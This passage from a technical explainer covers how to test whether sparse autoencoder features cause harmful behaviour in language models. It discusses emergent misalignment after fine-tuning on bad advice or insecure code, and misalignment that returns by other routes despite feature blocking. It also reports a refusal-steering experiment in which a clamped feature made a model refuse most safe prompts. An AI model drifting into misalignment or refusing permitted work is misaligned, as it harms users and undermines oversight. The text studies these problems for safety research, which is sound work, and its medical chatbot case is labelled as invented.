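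In the GPT-2 experiment on completing sentences with the right name, new places and objects lowered the average effect of removing a feature only from 0.89 to 0.79 logits, much less than rewording the sentences did. But when Munigety used eight names that weren't in the SAE's training data, the most active feature for each name was one of three that weren't among the ten selected. Similarly, features found with one list of poisons may not be the ones a model uses for another.

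Selectivity was also a poor guide to influence. The feature for "Sid" fired 321 times as strongly when Sid was the right answer as when he was the wrong one, yet removing it caused a drop of only 0.34 logits. The feature for "Jane" had a ratio of 19, and removing it caused a drop of 1.16. Across the ten features, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. Ten features are too few to establish a rule, but the result is a good reason to ablate even features that look unusually selective.

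The rewording halved the features' ablation effects. When used as monitors, the features still separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly, although false alarms rose from 1% to 4%. A feature can therefore be reliable for monitoring even if it is a poor target for intervention.

### Matched random features

A control feature should fire about as often and as strongly as the candidate. A feature drawn at random from the whole dictionary probably won't fire on the test prompts at all, so its score will be zero and almost any candidate will beat it. With suitable controls, the probability that a useless feature would do as well as the candidate is roughly

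p = (1 + number of controls with an effect at least as large) / (1 + number of controls)

With 20 controls, p can't go below 1/21, or about 0.05. Longer shortlists need more controls to limit false discoveries.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, a July 2026 study of Gemma 2 2B, shows how large the difference from controls can be. In one task, the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to pairs of trigger words, such as the label "find" for the pair "produce" and "smell". The model must then give the right label when the trigger words appear among unrelated words. The researchers selected features that were active at the last token on at least 90% of the examples and were similarly consistent within groups of related prompts. Nine features in a TopK SAE qualified.

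Removing all nine selected features at the last token cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. For comparison, the researchers removed 20 control sets of nine other features, matched for how often and how strongly they fired. Accuracy averaged 93.6% across these sets, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Removing the selected features hurt performance more than removing the controls in all twelve combinations of four tasks and three kinds of SAE, but sometimes only slightly more. On a copying task with a ReLU SAE, accuracy was 95.7% without the selected features and 98.3% without the controls.

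The matching can't have been exact, because the researchers had already selected every feature that met the frequency thresholds. This mismatch might explain a gap of two or three points, but it is very unlikely to explain one of 75. The test also doesn't show that each of the nine features matters, since they were all removed together. None of the tasks involved harmful behaviour.

### Features that match but never fire

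Researchers sometimes identify a feature by its direction, for example when its decoder vector points in nearly the same direction as a linear probe for harmful intent. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested how far such a match can be trusted, using a tiny synthetic model whose true features are known. The model had to store 32 features in 8 dimensions, and it kept 22 and dropped the 10 least important.

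Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on this model and matched each of the 22 true features to the SAE feature with the closest decoder direction, ignoring the sign. The next step was to give the model inputs containing only one true feature, zero its match, and calculate

ablation specificity = fall in the target output / average absolute change in the other outputs

A value near 1 means the ablation affected the target no more than anything else. The median was 169 for a good SAE but exactly zero for a deliberately poor one, because 17 of the poor SAE's 22 matched features never fired when their true feature was present.

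The paper's abstract overstates this result. It reports that up to 77% of the features that passed a cosine threshold of 0.90 had no causal effect, but the 77% is 17 of all 22 matches, and only one of those 17 had passed the threshold. The numbers also depend on the training run. When Bal retrained both SAEs under stricter conditions, 18 of the poor SAE's 22 matches passed, and three of those 18 never fired. In the good SAE, all 22 passed and two never fired.

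The two failures in the good SAE had cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, so a stricter threshold wouldn't have caught them. The toy model had stored some pairs of features as opposite directions, and the SAE used one feature for each pair. Since SAE activations are never negative, that feature activated for only one member of the pair, and zeroing it had no effect on the other. Yet steering with a negative multiple of the SAE feature's direction raised the other member's output very precisely, with specificities of 310 and 203 in the two cases.

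A feature can therefore fail the ablation test and pass the steering test. Bal recommends first checking how often the matched feature fires when the concept is present, which requires only the SAE's encoder. In a trial on GPT-2 with 83 concepts, only seven had a matched feature with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those features never fired. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often this happens in real models.

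### Steering up and down

Steering tests whether more of the feature leads to more harm and less of it to less. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, require both. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on bad financial advice until it showed emergent misalignment, then gave each feature the score

score = (rise in misalignment when steering the original model toward harm) + (fall in misalignment when steering the misaligned model away from it)

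"Toward harm" means the way fine-tuning had changed the feature. If a feature had weakened, they subtracted its direction in the original model and added it in the misaligned one. They started with the 250 features that had strengthened most and the 250 that had weakened most. Testing these at one fixed strength in each direction reduced them to about 80. They then tried a range of strengths on each, allowing at most 10% of answers to be incoherent, and kept 20.

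The second half of the score matters because a feature that can produce a behaviour may not be what caused it in the model under study, as with the "provocative" feature OpenAI found.

A feature with a clear label still needs a steering test. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six sparsity levels. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a feature from examples and then predict which other texts would activate it. They measured steering by having a judge score each steered answer from 0 to 2 on expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made it zero.

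The rankings of the 90 SAEs by interpretability and by steering performance had a Kendall's tau of 0.298. Tau is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there were no ties, the more interpretable SAE of a pair also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, where tau was 0.54, and disappeared in the least sparse ones.

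The researchers then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the probability of the model's top next token. This raised the average steering scores from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, still low on a scale that goes up to 2. Among the selected features, tau was only 0.08 and no longer distinguishable from zero. The study compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't directly show whether an interpretable feature steers better than an obscure one in the same SAE. But it gives little support for choosing features by how easy they are to describe.

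A failed steering test isn't conclusive either. The Gemma study with the matched controls also found that removing a single feature rarely shifted the logits in a consistent direction across many contexts. The effects were especially inconsistent for features involved in copying or following a rule, probably because the right word changes from prompt to prompt. Such a feature can be essential to a behaviour even if amplifying it doesn't push the output in any particular direction.

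### Whole answers and harmless prompts

A judge of free-form answers needs separate labels for answers that are neither harmful nor useful. Otherwise, an intervention that made the model write nonsense would seem to have fixed the harmful behavior. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had their judges mark refusals, incoherent text, obvious satire and off-topic replies separately and grade everything else from 1 to 5, with 4 and 5 counting as misaligned. They averaged the final results over two judge models but had used only one of them to select features.

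Testing on harmless prompts can reveal damage that doesn't show up on harmful ones. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini safer by amplifying a feature that promotes refusal. They found the feature among those that fired when the model refused a request for a firebomb manual, then clamped it to 10 or 12 throughout each answer. For comparison, they tried a system prompt that told the model to consider safety.

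| Intervention | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

At the higher setting, the model refused most safe prompts and scored close to chance (25%) on MMLU. The researchers found no refusals on MMLU. The model gave wrong answers, with a strong preference for option C. Clamping also cut the average success rate of attacks spread over several turns from 55.9% to 42.7% or 32.6%. The system prompt cut that rate to 29.4% with almost no loss of ability.

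O'Brien and colleagues then amplified a feature for Western philosophy. Benchmark scores fell again, sometimes by more than with the refusal feature, and in one answer the model said Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The loss of ability seems to come from holding a feature at a high value rather than from anything specific to refusal. They used a small SAE on an early layer, but refusal steering in Llama 3.1 8B also lowered MMLU, from 68.0% to 59.1%.

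Any steering test should include a control feature amplified by the same amount as the candidate. If both features reduce harmful answers and damage general ability, the drop in harmful answers may just be part of that damage.

### An invented case

The following case and all its numbers are invented. A medical chatbot sometimes tells users that a dangerous combination of medicines is safe. Comparing activations gives a shortlist that includes features for reassurance, medicine names and urging the user to act quickly. The researcher tests the shortlisted features on 100 new prompts, with 200 matched controls for each feature, and has a judge grade 1,000 answers per condition. The difference in rates between two conditions then has a standard error of at most about 2 percentage points.

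| Test | Reassurance | Medicine names | Urging haste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-out score on new prompts, in logits | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Score that 5% of matched controls exceed | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Harmful answers after removal (intact: 25%) | 13% | 17% | 24% |
| Harmful answers when steering down (intact: 25%) | 9% | 16% | 12% |
| Harmful answers to harmless prompts when steering up (intact: 1%) | 19% | 1% | 15% |
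| Correct answers to ordinary medical questions after removal (intact: 90%) | 89% | 58% | 90% |
| Verdict | Passes | Topic detector | Redundant |

The reassurance feature passes every test. About half of the harmful answers remain without it, so it is a cause of the behaviour but not the only one.

The medicine feature shouldn't be called harmful, even though it outscores its controls and removing it clearly lowers the rate of harmful answers. Steering it up doesn't make the model give harmful answers to harmless prompts, and removing it ruins the model's answers to ordinary medical questions. The advice becomes less dangerous only because the model can no longer identify which medicines the user means.

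The haste feature fails the ablation test, yet steering up with it increases harmful answers and steering down reduces them, which suggests that something else compensates when the feature is removed. The researcher then uses joint ablation and finds a second feature, for urgency, with almost the same decoder direction and a score of 0.05. Removing both features gives a score of 0.66, well above 0.18, which only 5% of matched control pairs exceed. It also lowers the rate of harmful answers to 14% with no loss on ordinary questions. Steering down with the haste feature alone worked because subtracting its direction also offsets the urgency feature. The two features cause harm as a pair, though neither would pass the ablation test alone.

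### Blocking features during fine-tuning

A further test is whether a located feature helps prevent harm. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used their 20 features to retrain Llama on the same bad advice without the emergent misalignment. They ran a frozen copy of the original model alongside the one in training and added a penalty to the usual loss:

L = L_fine-tuning + λ · average over answer tokens of [ Σ_(k in K⁺) max(0, z_k − z_k⁰)² + Σ_(k in K⁻) max(0, z_k⁰ − z_k)² ]

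Here z_k is a feature's activation in the model being trained and z_k⁰ is its activation in the frozen copy. K⁺ contains the selected features that had strengthened in the misaligned model, and K⁻ contains those that had weakened. If a feature in K⁺ has activation 2 in the frozen copy, a rise to 3 adds 1 to the penalty and a fall to 1 adds nothing.

Without the penalty, 40% of the answers to 29 held-out prompts were misaligned. With λ at 1,000, the rate fell to 21%, with almost no increase in incoherence. With λ at 100,000, it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after the SAE kept incoherence near its normal level while misalignment fell from 38% to 3%.

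The same 20 features also worked when the researchers trained on six domains of bad advice or insecure code. At λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% on average and incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points. The models still learned the narrow task of giving bad advice in the training domain, and their ability to do it fell by only 4.1% in relative terms. The method gave a better trade-off than the four alternatives tested, including a KL penalty that keeps the outputs close to the original model's.

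Two controls support the choice of features. Blocking 20 random features had no effect, though this is a weak control because the researchers didn't match the features for activity. Blocking the 20 features whose activations had shifted most was a harder comparison, and it reduced misalignment only partly, so steering had added useful information to the activation ranking. The blocked models did better on the 44 prompts used for selection than on the 29 held-out prompts, so the held-out figures are more reliable. Even those may be somewhat optimistic, because both sets of prompts came from the same line of research.

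Misalignment returned when training continued for more epochs, even with a strong penalty. It also returned with the later layers frozen, so those layers weren't necessary for the workaround. Replacing the activation at the SAE's layer with the original model's for every generated token removed the misalignment again. The harmful signal was evidently at that layer in a form the 20 features didn't cover. Repeating the feature search turned up new features that could steer the model, and blocking these along with the original 20 kept misalignment lower. The original features did contribute to the misalignment, but training could also produce it in other ways.

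### Ablating concepts during fine-tuning

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, remove unwanted concepts throughout training instead of penalizing their growth. If the perpendicular unit vectors u_i span the chosen directions, each activation becomes

h − Σ_i (u_i · h) u_i

Ablating the directions during training removes everything along them, including any part in the SAE's reconstruction error, and stops gradients from flowing through them. After training, the model runs without the ablation.

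They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and Mistral Small 24B on insecure code. They took directions from SAE features and from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the activations. They read example texts for each direction and picked the directions related to crime, violence or secrecy. With the PCA directions, misalignment fell by a factor of 18 in Qwen and 6 in Mistral, and the models still learned to write insecure code. SAE features also reduced misalignment, but by less.

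Directions chosen by reading worked better than random ones or the top-ranked ones. The models were also much less misaligned than models that wrote equally insecure code after training on fewer insecure examples, so the method didn't work merely by slowing down learning.

SAE features did better than PCA on multiple-choice tasks where all the training data contained a misleading cue. On some of these tasks, accuracy on questions with the cue reversed rose from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. The method failed on a task that required distinguishing subject-verb agreement from pronoun choice, because the researchers couldn't find separate features for the two.

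A reader of the researchers' post pointed out that zero is an arbitrary value here. If activations normally have a component of −2 along a harmful direction, setting it to zero moves them 2 units toward harm. This could still prevent misalignment, because a model whose activations are already pushed toward harm during training may learn less of the harmful behaviour itself. Casademunt and colleagues therefore tested the two parts of their method, changing activations and blocking gradients, separately. In one model, changing only the activations worked almost as well as the full method. In the other, it had no effect, while blocking only the gradients achieved most of the full method's effect. So if misalignment falls after concept ablation, that doesn't prove the model would otherwise have learned the behaviour through that concept, since the shift in activations may have caused the fall.
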